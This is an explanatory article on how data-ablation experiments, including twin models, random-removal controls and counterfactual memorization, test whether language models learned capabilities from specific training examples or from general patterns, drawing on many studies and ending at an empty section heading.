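# Training With and Without: How Data Ablations Test Whether a Model Learned a Capability from Specific Examples or General Principles

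## What the experiment compares and what its outcomes mean

A data ablation is an experiment in which researchers train a machine-learning model without some of its training data to see what that data contributed. They compare it with a model that differs only in its training data. With language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, researchers use this comparison to test whether a model can do something because its training text contained examples of it or because the model worked it out from the rest of the text. They can't determine this from the finished model alone.

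### How training produces a capability

A language model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, describe the usual training procedure. The parameters start at random values. The developers shuffle the training text, divide it into batches, and compute for each batch a loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that in fact came next. Then they move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

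θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

Here θₜ is the parameters after step t, Bₜ is the batch, η is the size of the step, and ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Pythia, the family of open models that Lesci and colleagues studied, trained for 143,000 steps with about 2.1 million tokens in each batch. Developers of commercial models add later stages, such as fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, more selective set of examples.

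Every batch changes the same parameters, whether it contains solved equations or a cake recipe. As a result, nobody can read off from the parameters afterwards which text produced which ability.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, represent an ability by a set of test items, each an input with its correct output, and a metric that scores the model on them. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "ability". A model "can multiply", on this definition, to the extent that it correctly answers a particular set of multiplication problems, and an ablation's result holds for that set and that metric.

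### Why a high score does not reveal its source

Testing a model on data it has not seen is an old safeguard in machine learning against mistaking recall for skill. The safeguard has weakened with language models, whose training text runs to trillions of tokens. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) point out in *Lexical Popularity* that most developers neither release this text nor document it properly. This makes it hard to say what "unseen" means.

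Open training data does not solve the problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's public training data for semantic duplicates, which are texts that pose or solve the same problem as a test item in different words. For example, one test problem required a function that flattens a nested list, and the corpus contained a program that did this by a different method. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test of competitive programming. The filters that developers use to keep test items out of training data mostly look for matching strings. The best filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together caught 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and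 under 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

This difficulty also affects the tests that developers use for their strongest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a standard software engineering test as "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later noted that the pass rate of leading models on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Either a large improvement in programming ability or more of the test in the training data could explain this rise.

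Correlations between training data and accuracy give limited evidence of how a model learned a capability. Ruzzetti and colleagues counted how often the word sequences of each test item occurred in the training data of four open models. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy differed by up to 20% between items with common wording and items with rare wording. But items with rare wording may also be harder for reasons unrelated to exposure. When they swapped nouns and verbs for synonyms, which were generally rarer, accuracy fell on several tests. This is better evidence that wording matters, but identifying the training text responsible requires changing the training text.

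### Twin models and the random-removal control

Twin models are two models trained alike except for the data under test. The removal set is the data that researchers take out, mask or replace for one of them, the ablated twin. Researchers choose the removal set using a distinction between direct and indirect evidence that linguists drew long before language models existed. Direct evidence is training examples that show the tested capability, and indirect evidence is other data from which a learner could infer it. In an example from *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026), a learner of English might pick up the rules for moving a phrase to the front of a statement ("that book, I liked") from questions, which also move a phrase to the front ("which book did you like?"). Most ablations remove direct evidence and test how well the model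 learns the capability from indirect evidence.

Researchers must decide what counts as direct evidence. Yang and colleagues include a sentence only if it supports the correct grammatical rule and counts against the simpler, wrong one. They acknowledge that sentences outside this definition may contain important cues.

Removing particular examples also leaves a model with less training data. To separate the two effects, researchers train a random-removal control, a model that loses an equal amount of unrelated data. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia and used a statistical method to pick out the 60,000 sentences of indirect evidence that mattered most for a point of grammar (about 2.5% of the corpus). They removed these sentences and retrained from scratch with the same starting parameters, data order and settings. For the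 control, they removed 60,000 other sentences, matched for length and word frequency. Across 15 points of grammar and five starting models, removing the selected sentences always reduced accuracy more than removing the matched ones, by 3 to 44 percentage points and typically about 12.

The control can also produce evidence against the hypothesis. In one experiment in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers deleted 244 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples that they predicted would induce bad behavior, and separately deleted 244 at random. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the targeted deletion left far less bad behavior than the random one. With GPT-4.1, the random deletion left less, and a second, independent selection gave the same ordering. Nobody would have noticed this reversal without the control, though it may not mean much because there was little misbehavior to remove in either case.

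Some designs avoid reducing the amount of training data instead of correcting for the reduction. Yang and colleagues built two corpora with the same number of sentences, one with direct evidence and one without. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) left every token in place but excluded the tokens under test from the loss, so the model read them but was not trained to predict them.

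### The quantity of interest

Write D for the full training data, R for the removal set, and S(D) for the test score of a model trained on D. The effect of the removal set is the expected score with it minus the expected score without it:

effect of R = E[S(D)] − E[S(D without R)]

The E stands for an average over training runs. Two runs on identical data end in somewhat different models, because the starting parameters, the order of the data and small hardware effects differ. This seed noise can be as large as the effect under study. With a random-removal control, where C is a random set as large as R, the comparison becomes:

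effect specific to R = E[S(D without C)] − E[S(D without R)]

When R is a single example and the score is performance on that example, the first formula gives counterfactual memorization, which the next section covers.

Lesci and colleagues point out that an average over many runs describes an architecture and a training recipe, not any one finished model. A given model was trained either with the data or without it, and nobody can observe how it would have turned out otherwise. Reusing the starting parameters and data order, as Dai and colleagues did, makes the two runs more alike, but they still differ in more than the removed sentences, because removing sentences changes which of the remaining ones share a batch.

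### A ladder of removals

A model can both memorize and generalize, and one can help the other, so asking which it did is a poor question for such an experiment. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes how memorizing an exception, such as the penguin among birds, can protect the general rule from distortion, and how repeating examples early in training can speed up the learning of mechanisms that the model later uses on new examples. A better question is how distantly related to the tested problem the remaining training data can be before the capability fails. This suggests a ladder of removals, in which each rung removes everything the rung below it does and more. The table illustrates this with the problem 37 × 48.

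| Rung | What leaves the training data | What survival would show |
|---|---|---|
| Same item | Every text containing "37 × 48 = 1776" | The answer does not depend on recalling that line |
| Near copies | Also "48 times 37", and word problems about 37 boxes of 48 eggs | It does not depend on recalling the problem in other words |
| Same problem type | All products of two two-digit numbers | The model can extend what it learned from smaller or larger products |
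| Same skill | All multiplication | The model can build multiplication from other arithmetic, such as repeated addition |
| Whole domain | All arithmetic | The ability draws on structure outside arithmetic altogether |

Most contamination checks look only for verbatim overlap. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) tested whether a method of choosing training text owed its advantage to overlap with the tests. The researchers deleted every row of the corpus that shared a run of 13 tokens with the test material, 0.13% of the rows, and retrained a model of 1.34 billion parameters from scratch. The method's lead over randomly chosen text shrank only from 4.13 to 3.40 points, so verbatim overlap explains little of it. The paper also rules out contamination as an explanation, but the removal doesn't support that conclusion, because filters of the same kind missed well over 90% of semantic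 duplicates in the Olmo search.

An experiment that added examples instead of removing them shows how much broader removals matter. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on the half used for training, and to 87% on the other half. Removing a test item and all its copies would therefore leave most of the benefit in place, because other problems from the same test also provide it. Accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles stayed flat at 28%, which suggests that the gain did not extend beyond the problem type, but the model was so close to guessing on those puzzles that the comparison is weak. How far the gain extends also varies by test. After training on rewritten MBPP problems, the model also improved on a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%.

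The broadest removals discard a lot of data. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tried to keep numbers out of a model's general language training by spelling out numerals as words and discarding texts that still contained mathematical symbols or other characters outside ordinary prose. They kept 45% of the documents. A removal that large takes away much besides arithmetic, which makes a suitable control harder to build.

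### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a multiple-choice test has four options per question, so guessing yields 25%. The full model scores 90%, the random-removal control scores 88%, and the ablated model, which was trained without the removal set, scores 60%.

The raw drop is 30 points, but the control lost 2 points from having less data, so the removal set accounts for 88 − 60 = 28 points. A model that had learned nothing would still score 25%, so the control scored 88 − 25 = 63 points above chance. The removal set accounts for 28 of those 63 points, or 44%, and the ablated model reached the other 35 without it.

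The 44% is not the fraction memorized. The removed examples may have taught a general method, as the MuSR examples apparently did for items outside the training half. In that case, removing them would lower the score even if the model had memorized nothing. The remaining 35 points may also include recall of copies that the filter missed.

These shares also can't be added together. Suppose either of two collections of worked problems is enough to teach the skill. Removing just one has no effect, but removing both nearly eliminates the skill, so each collection has a share of zero while the two together have a share of nearly 100%. If the skill needed both collections, each would have a share of 100% on its own.

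The share also depends on the scale used. Many researchers measure in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, because a step from 88% to 94% is harder than one from 50% to 56%. On that scale, the same invented scores give the removal set a share of 51% instead of 44%. The example does establish a causal effect. Nadkarni and colleagues stress that a causal effect does not require the data to be the only cause or the score to fall to zero without them.

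### Reading the outcomes

An ablated model can score as well as its control, somewhat worse, or no better than chance. Occasionally it scores higher than the control. Each result has an obvious interpretation, but other explanations are possible.

| Outcome | Obvious reading | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No drop | The rest of the data was enough | Copies remained; other direct examples did the same work; the test was too easy or too noisy to register a loss |
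| Partial drop | Direct and indirect evidence both contributed | The skill is late, not limited; some kinds of item failed entirely while others were untouched; the control did not match the removal set |
| Collapse to chance | The skill needed its own examples | The model lacks a symbol or answer format, not the skill; the removal took prerequisites with it; the model is too small or its training too short |
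| Rise | The examples were harmful | Seed noise; the removal changed the mix of what remained |

Dai and colleagues got the outcome in the first row. For five points of grammar, they also removed 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, and accuracy fell less than when they removed the same number of sentences of indirect evidence. Direct examples could still be important, because the corpus contained more of them than the team removed, and the remaining ones may have been enough.

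A partial drop is the result most open to dispute, because a score at the end of training measures the model at only one point. If the ablated model is learning the same things as the unablated model, only later, the gap depends more on when the researchers stopped training than on what the model could learn. Marosi and Antal found this kind of delay in chess models that received only a tenth of the training signal for answering a check. When they instead removed an equal density of unrelated targets, the skill appeared on schedule, so a general loss of data did not cause the delay.

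Zeng and colleagues observed a collapse when they trained models of up to 124 million parameters on sums of single digits in which zero never appeared as a term or as the whole answer. None of the models could then solve problems with zero, whether or not they had first been trained on ordinary language. Part of the difficulty seems to be extrapolating past the edge of the familiar range. When the researchers withheld other digits one at a time, the model did best with those in the middle of the range and badly on nine as well as zero. Nobody considers nine a conceptual leap, so the collapse may not simply mean that zero is a new concept that can't be learned from positive numbers alone. The models may also have struggled with the symbol itself, because they had seen "0" only as the last digit of answers like 10, never as a number on its own. The model with language training needed relatively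 few zero problems to improve. It passed 60% accuracy with 64 of them among 10,000 training examples, and 90% with 1,024.

The metric can also make a capability appear to collapse. Marosi and Antal trained a chess model without any signal for replies to check. It put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, against 2% for its fully trained counterpart, so it looks badly broken at choosing a move. But among the legal replies, its highest-probability move was the one actually played 64% of the time, against 68% for the counterpart.

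Scores can also rise when evidence is removed. Yang and colleagues tested whether models learn that English speakers contract "want to" to "wanna" in some questions and not in others. Small transformers trained on 10 million words scored 65% when the corpus included direct evidence for several other grammatical rules, and 78% when that evidence was removed. The corpus never held direct evidence about "wanna", so the change must have come from the other sentences or from chance. The researchers suggest that removing ordinary questions made the "wanna" questions relatively more prominent. That is possible, but the removed sentences made up less than 0.3% of the total, and scores varied widely across the three runs that included them.

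Researchers usually need more than one kind of measurement to tell these explanations apart. They can measure performance by comparing the twins' scores on the test items. They can trace the solution path, or how a model reaches its answer, through its written steps, its pattern of errors or its internal computation. They can also measure speed, which is how much training a model needs before the skill appears, or before it returns once they put the examples back.

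## Removing one example at a time

The smallest data ablation removes a single training example. If models do well on an example only when they have trained on it, the rest of the data was not enough to teach it. Counterfactual memorization measures how much a model's performance on an example depends on having trained on it.

The measure began with image classifiers. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, defined it as the probability that a model labels an image correctly when the image was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the definition to text:

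mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), when S contains x] − E[M(A(S), x), when S lacks x]

Here x is a document, S is a random subset of the training data, and A(S) is the model trained on S. M is that model's score on x, the share of the document's tokens that it predicts correctly from the preceding text. The averages are over both the random subsets and the training runs.

### Sorting models by what they saw

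Training one model with the document and one without gives a nearly useless estimate of the document's effect, because the random seed also changes the results. Repeating the comparison enough times to average out that noise takes a lot of compute. Feldman and Zhang calculated that getting the standard deviation of each estimate below 0.1 for a set of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs.

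The researchers avoided retraining for every example by leaving out many examples at once. They trained one collection of models, each on its own random subset of the data, so for any example some of the models saw it and others didn't. For each example, they sorted the same models into those two groups.

A hypothetical case with eight models and two documents, a recipe and a stock report written from a template, shows the procedure:

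| Model | Saw the recipe | Accuracy on the recipe | Saw the stock report | Accuracy on the stock report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 82% | no | 89% |
| 2 | no | 31% | yes | 93% |
| 3 | yes | 78% | yes | 91% |
| 4 | yes | 85% | no | 91% |
| 5 | no | 27% | yes | 94% |
| 6 | yes | 75% | no | 88% |
| 7 | no | 24% | no | 92% |
| 8 | no | 30% | yes | 90% |

The four models trained on the recipe average 80% on it, and the other four average 28%, so its counterfactual memorization is 0.52. For the stock report, the averages are 92% and 90%, which gives 0.02. A single pair of models could give a misleading estimate. On the stock report, the difference is 6 points for models 5 and 6 and −2 points for models 8 and 7. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy, proves that two models trained on complementary halves of a dataset give an estimate that is correct on average, but warns that the estimate from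 one such pair is noisy.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three datasets: RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and Wiki40B (Wikipedia). Each model had 112 million parameters and trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents from its dataset, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. To check whether 400 models were enough, they ranked the documents using separate groups of models and compared the rankings. Agreement was already close to its maximum with 96 models per group.

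### Which texts score high

The highest scores went to unusual text, such as passages in capital letters, tables, lists and documents that mix languages. A press announcement in capitals scored 0.65 and a soup recipe 0.58. News reports of particular events came next, with a story about a suspended Texas student at 0.28. Reports on stock options that differed only in the company and the figures scored about 0.04.

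Low scores had two different causes. Models predicted template text well whether or not they had trained on the document, and they predicted some badly garbled text poorly even after training on it. The score is the difference in performance with and without the document in training, so it was low in both cases. Documents of medium difficulty had the highest scores.

The training schedule also inflated the scores. Each model went through its data 60 times and began to overfit after about five passes. Developers of large models usually make far fewer passes, so the scores themselves don't apply to those models, though the ranking of text types may.

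Zhang and colleagues also scored the same two groups of models on a different document, because a document's effect on itself doesn't show whether the model learned anything from it that helps with other text. For a typical document outside the training data, no single training document made a noticeable difference. The few large effects came mostly from near-identical articles, such as two websites' copies of the same wire story. These results fit the idea that models handle new text using patterns that many documents share, but they would also fit a model that had memorized something from many copies.

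### Why rare cases may need memorizing

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory that memorization is part of how a model generalizes to rare cases. Real data contain a long tail of rare types, many of which appear only once in a training set. Suppose that 1,000 training images look like nothing else in the set, and that half are mislabeled and half are correctly labeled pictures of rare things. A learner can't tell the two halves apart. If it memorizes all 1,000, it will recognize the rare things when they appear again, which it couldn't do if it memorized none. The mislabeled images will do little harm because few new images resemble them.

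The researchers trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a smaller one, each on a random 70% of the images. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than average ones, which is hard to explain if memorization only stores errors. The gap is small, though, and much of the loss came from having about a third less data.

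A more selective removal tests the theory better. On CIFAR-100, the researchers looked for pairs in which a memorized training image substantially raised accuracy on one test image. They found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images, and 774 of those test images depended on a single training image. They then retrained 100 times without the training images in these pairs. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Nearly all the benefit of these training images went to the test images they resembled.

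Here, the model generalizes from training images to very similar test images. In the pairs with the strongest influence, the two images were almost always near duplicates or photographs from the same session, so part of the effect comes from overlap between training and test data. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and their images mostly looked alike but did not come from the same set. These results support the theory well for image labels, but they don't show whether a skill such as arithmetic has a similar long tail.

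Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that was 720 times faster. They trained a network once on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. With this method, just 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The earlier layers had already learned from the images that each subset left out.

### One row in one batch

Averaging over random subsets blurs the effect of a single example, because thousands of others are added or removed along with it. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) changed one example and held everything else fixed. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using the same eight random seeds in each of four conditions.

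Training took 9,536 steps, and each batch held 256 rows of 1,024 tokens. At step 200, the researchers replaced one row in three of the four conditions. Each new row contained a different 194-token passage surrounded by the same filler. The passages were a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly filled in for the Beatles' drummer Ringo Starr in 1964, a matching story about an invented pianist named Gizmo Harrington, and a string of random characters. The fourth condition, the twin, kept its original row. The researchers compared digital fingerprints of the parameters to check that the four models that shared a seed were exactly identical before the replacement. Training after that point was deterministic, so any later difference came from the replaced row.

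The experiment measured learning by comparing models trained on one prose passage with models trained on the other. Fifty steps after the replacement, models predicted the passage they had trained on better than the other models did, by 0.039 nats for the invented story and 0.044 nats for the true one. A nat is a unit of prediction error, and a difference of 0.04 means that the model gave each token about 4% more probability on average. All eight seeds showed the effect for both passages. At the end of training, the differences were 0.0095 nats for the invented story and −0.0093 for the true one, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

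How much these null results mean depends on the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference the experiment would detect 80% of the time, given the variation between seeds. For the invented story, it was 0.025 nats. The early effect was about 1.6 times as large, so the researchers would very probably have detected it if it had lasted at full strength, but they could have missed a weaker one. For the true story, the minimum was 0.079 nats, nearly twice the early effect, so the final test could easily have missed the effect even if it had not faded at all. The evidence for forgetting therefore comes mainly from the invented story.

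Replacing a row changed all 1,024 of its tokens, and by the end of training the models had also drifted from their twins in other ways. On a passage that was not in its training data, one group of models differed from its twins by 0.052 nats, more than the early learning effect. If each model had been compared only with its twin, this drift could have been mistaken for memory of the passage.

The distance between the models' parameters grew while the effect on the passage shrank. By the end, models with a replaced row were 44% as far from their twins as models with different seeds were from each other. Random characters moved the parameters about as far as prose did, so the distance between two models' parameters is a poor guide to what one of them learned from an example. In their preregistered main test, Speck and Shepard checked whether the true and invented stories led to different loss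 barriers, meaning how far prediction error rises along a straight line between two models' parameters. The difference was 0.0068, below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032, so they detected no effect of content there either.

These results come from one model size, two prose passages and a single point about 2% of the way through training, and the passage comparison was exploratory. When an example appears near the end of training, its effect has less time to fade, so removing it could seem to matter more for that reason alone. If removing an early example has no measurable effect, the model may never have learned it, or may have learned it and then lost it.

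Some evidence points to more durable memories. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) followed complex sequences that apparently appeared only once in the training data of two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. The models had not memorized most of them. For the rest, the accuracy of recall rose and fell between checkpoints without a steady decline. Some sequences that seemed forgotten at step 10,000 were recalled again by step 19,000, so a test at one checkpoint could miss them. But the study had no matching model trained without the sequences, and its check for repeats looked for exact matches of at least 30 tokens. One of its examples is a blogger's disclaimer, the kind of text that blogs copy from one another with small changes, so later copies could have refreshed the memory.

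### When near copies remain

Training text is full of repetition. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4. If a thousand near copies of a passage remain, deleting one of them barely changes the model, even if it learned to recite the passage entirely from those copies.

Training on random subsets doesn't solve this problem. In Zhang and colleagues' design, a model trained without a given document still had a one-in-four chance of being trained on each copy of it. With ten copies, the probability that all of them were left out is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. With a thousand, it is practically zero, so the models counted as trained without the text were all trained on a copy of it. Among the roughly 38,000 RealNews documents that had a near duplicate, memorization scores did fall as the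 number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) created the problem deliberately in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They took 1,000 question-and-answer records without copies and 100 that they included in five versions, which differed by a single token in the answer. Then they trained 1,000 models of 1.3 billion parameters on random halves of the collection. The average memorization score was 1.41 for records without copies and 0.50 for those with copies (the score here is a difference in loss, so it can exceed 1). Yet when the models were given the questions, their answers for the copied records scored about five times higher on a standard measure of similarity to the original answers.

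The experiment also suggests a way to spot redundancy. A record without copies had about nine times as much influence on the model's prediction for that record as the next most influential record did, while for a record with copies the ratio was only 1.3. Computing these ratios requires measuring the influence of every record on every other, which is feasible for 1,500 records but not for a web-sized corpus.

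Even loose copies can have this effect. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten versions of a 100-token passage into fine-tuning data and measured how reliably they could then tell that the model had seen it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ten exact copies scored 0.90 and a single copy scored 0.59. Ten versions with four tokens changed in each still scored 0.87, and ten with 32 changed scored 0.68. Deduplication tools that look for long exact matches would miss many such versions.

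Deleting every exact copy of a sequence from the training data may not stop a retrained model from completing it word for word. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens. They collected every 50-token document opening that a model could complete word for word from its first half, then deleted these sequences from the training data and trained again from scratch. When they deleted only exact matches, the new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the new models completed about 1%.

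Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a random selection of the survivors and found near duplicates of every one, so the 40% survival rate does not by itself show that the models had worked the text out for themselves. As the filter became stricter, more of the survivors were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that part of the sequence. The researchers found no case that required anything more creative.

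If removing one example has no measurable effect, the model didn't need that example, either because it learned a general principle or because the data contained another copy. The result is therefore no evidence that the model learned the principle. A large effect is more informative because it shows that the remaining data did not fully replace the example. To test for a general principle, researchers also have to remove the example's substitutes, which in practice means removing whole classes of documents.

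### Separating memorized text from predictable text

Retraining a large model once for every passage is impractical, so some researchers look for signs of memorization in the finished model. They usually test whether the model's output matches a training text, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024). This test also counts text that is easy to guess. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder, even if it has not memorized a document containing that sentence.

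Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, try to filter out such cases without retraining. They split a training passage into a prefix p and a suffix s, and call the passage memorized if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition requires the model to give the suffix a reasonably high probability after its own prefix. The second requires that probability to be much higher than the suffix's general probability, P(s), which the researchers estimate by averaging over 5,000 random prefixes from the training data. "John Doe" would be fairly likely after many prefixes, so the ratio of the two probabilities would be low. The threshold m depends on how much risk of leakage the user accepts. For n, the researchers use the model's average ratio on suffixes they consider easy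 to predict.

They checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization on 50 passages from Wikipedia, retraining a small GPT-2 model without each one. The correlation was 0.71, enough for a rough ranking, but it leaves about half the variation unexplained. In the largest models of two open families, LLaMA and OPT, between 55% and 90% of the passages that met the first condition failed the second. The highest figures were for four-token names, many of them famous people and places. Even among 1,000 passages known to occur only once in the training corpus, about 40% of those the model could reproduce counted as common. These percentages depend on the choice of n, and the researchers acknowledge that this choice has no guaranteed error rate.

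The metric accounts for suffixes that are likely after any text, but it doesn't separate recall from general skill. A model that can multiply gives "1776" a high probability after "37 × 48 =" and a low one after a random passage, and so does a model that has memorized the line. The ratio is high for both, so the metric would label both answers memorized. Testing the model on products missing from its training data would help tell the two cases apart.

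## Choosing and removing a whole class of examples

To test whether a model needs a certain kind of example, researchers have to find every example of that kind in a corpus too large to read, remove them all, and train again. Nadkarni and colleagues turned this into a general procedure with three decisions: which test items to study, which documents count as relevant to them, and how to alter those documents.

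### The recipe

The method requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters that its developers saved at intervals during training. It also requires the training data in its original order and the optimizer state at each checkpoint, which is a running record of recent gradients that the training software uses to scale the next step. With these, researchers can return to a checkpoint and repeat the next stretch of training, either on the same text or on altered text. This takes far less compute than a full training run.

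Call the earlier checkpoint Mₜ₋₁, the later one Mₜ, and the documents between them Dₜ. The selection function marks the test items on which the later checkpoint shows the behavior under study:

select(i, t) = 1 if the model shows the behavior on item i at checkpoint t, and 0 otherwise

The items with a value of 1 form the target set T. The matching function links documents to items:

match(d, i) = 1 if document d appears relevant to item i, and 0 otherwise

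The intervention function changes every document that matches at least one target item and leaves the others alone:

new(d) = alter(d) if match(d, i) = 1 for any i in T, and d otherwise

The researchers then train Mₜ₋₁ on the altered documents, which produces a new checkpoint M′ₜ, and compare the two:

effect = score(Mₜ on T) − score(M′ₜ on T)

To remove examples of the fact that Paris is the capital of France, researchers might find every document in Dₜ that contains both "France" and "Paris" and replace each one with a document about something else.

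Nadkarni and colleagues applied the recipe to OLMo 2, an open model family, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They selected facts that the model had only just learned, because documents in Dₜ can't explain how a model learned something it already knew or never learned. A fact qualified if the model got it wrong at every checkpoint before t, got it right at t, and kept getting it right until a set later point (step 10,000 for the smaller model and step 30,000 for the larger). They ran the experiments early in training because the models learned most of their facts then. The smaller model learned at least 80% of its facts by step 4,000.

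This kind of selection exaggerates the original model's ability because, by definition, the model answered every target item correctly. When the researchers repeated the same stretch of training on the same data, accuracy on the multiple-choice items described below was between 78% and 90% because of noise, which they attribute to spreading the work over many processors. If they had used the original run as the baseline, they would have wrongly attributed a drop of 10 to 22 points to the removal. They instead compared averages over three or five repeated runs.

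### Replacing documents that state a fact

The first experiment used facts that link two names, such as a country and its capital or a product and its maker. The researchers tried a narrow match, which required both names in the same document, and a broad match, which required only one. They replaced the matching documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch of training. More than 96% of the replacements had exactly as many tokens as the originals, so the amount of data stayed nearly constant.

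| Model and training steps | Target facts | Documents (tokens) replaced, both names | Documents (tokens) replaced, either name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1,500–2,000 | about 120 | 2.9% (6.1%) | 24.0% (37.3%) |
| 1B, 2,500–3,000 | about 365 | 4.7% (8.5%) | 35.0% (50.4%) |
| 7B, 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% (4.7%) | 43.7% (53.4%) |
| 7B, 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% (1.0%) | 17.3% (28.2%) |

The narrow replacement lowered accuracy on the target facts in all four cases, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer to that type of question. The broad replacement suppressed the learning completely.

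Those 30.7 to 66.5 points may reflect facts that a model had come close to learning from earlier documents that contained both names, so it would be a mistake to credit them to general principles. The altered stretch made up only 5% to 25% of the training steps so far, and the researchers left everything before it unchanged. Nadkarni and colleagues list this earlier exposure among several possible explanations, along with chains of documents that connect the two names indirectly.

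The broad replacement has the opposite problem because it removes everything that mentions France, including text from which a model might infer the capital. In two cases it replaced more than half of all tokens. To check for general damage, the researchers also tested the model on control items, which were all the facts outside the target set. Accuracy on these barely changed, so the replacement did not simply break the model. Still, control items are a weaker check than a random-removal control. The model had not yet learned some of them, so accuracy on those could not fall much, and it had known others for longer and may have held them more firmly. Replacing an equal number of random documents and testing the same target facts would show more directly whether those facts were just easily lost.

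The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They took facts that the model would learn in the following stretch and moved the documents with both names into the current one. Accuracy rose well above the majority baseline in every case, but not to 100%. Together, the removal and addition tests showed that for many of these facts, the documents helped but were neither strictly necessary nor sufficient.

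### Questions without names to search for

Many test questions don't contain a pair of names that can be used to find matching documents. One science question, for example, is about what photosynthetic protists use to create food (light energy). For such questions, Nadkarni and colleagues tried two search methods. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question and answer, giving more weight to rare words. Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) uses trained models to turn texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, and ranks documents by how similar their embeddings are to the question's. For each question, the researchers replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents with low-ranked ones. They used three tests: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and the science tests OpenBookQA and SciQ.

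| Test and model | Same data | Keyword matches replaced | Embedding matches replaced | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| MMLU, 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| SciQ, 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| SciQ, 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

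Every replacement lowered accuracy, but it always stayed above the baseline. The OpenBookQA figures come from only about 50 questions, so each question changes accuracy by about two percentage points.

Keyword matching had the larger effect throughout, but some of its advantage may come from replacing more text. On MMLU with the smaller model, it replaced slightly fewer documents than the embedding method (10.2% against 11.1%) but far more tokens (17.9% against 10.9%).

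Adding documents gave less uniform results. With the 7B model, adding keyword matches raised accuracy from 13.6% to 53.7% on MMLU and from 11.9% to 59.4% on SciQ. With the 1B model, accuracy rose only from 21.3% to 29.1% on MMLU and from 15.2% to 22.7% on OpenBookQA. Those two smaller gains are weak evidence of learning, because the researchers had chosen questions that the model got wrong at this point. This put its score below the 25% expected from guessing, so any change that only made the model guess differently would have raised its score toward that level.

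### The matching problem

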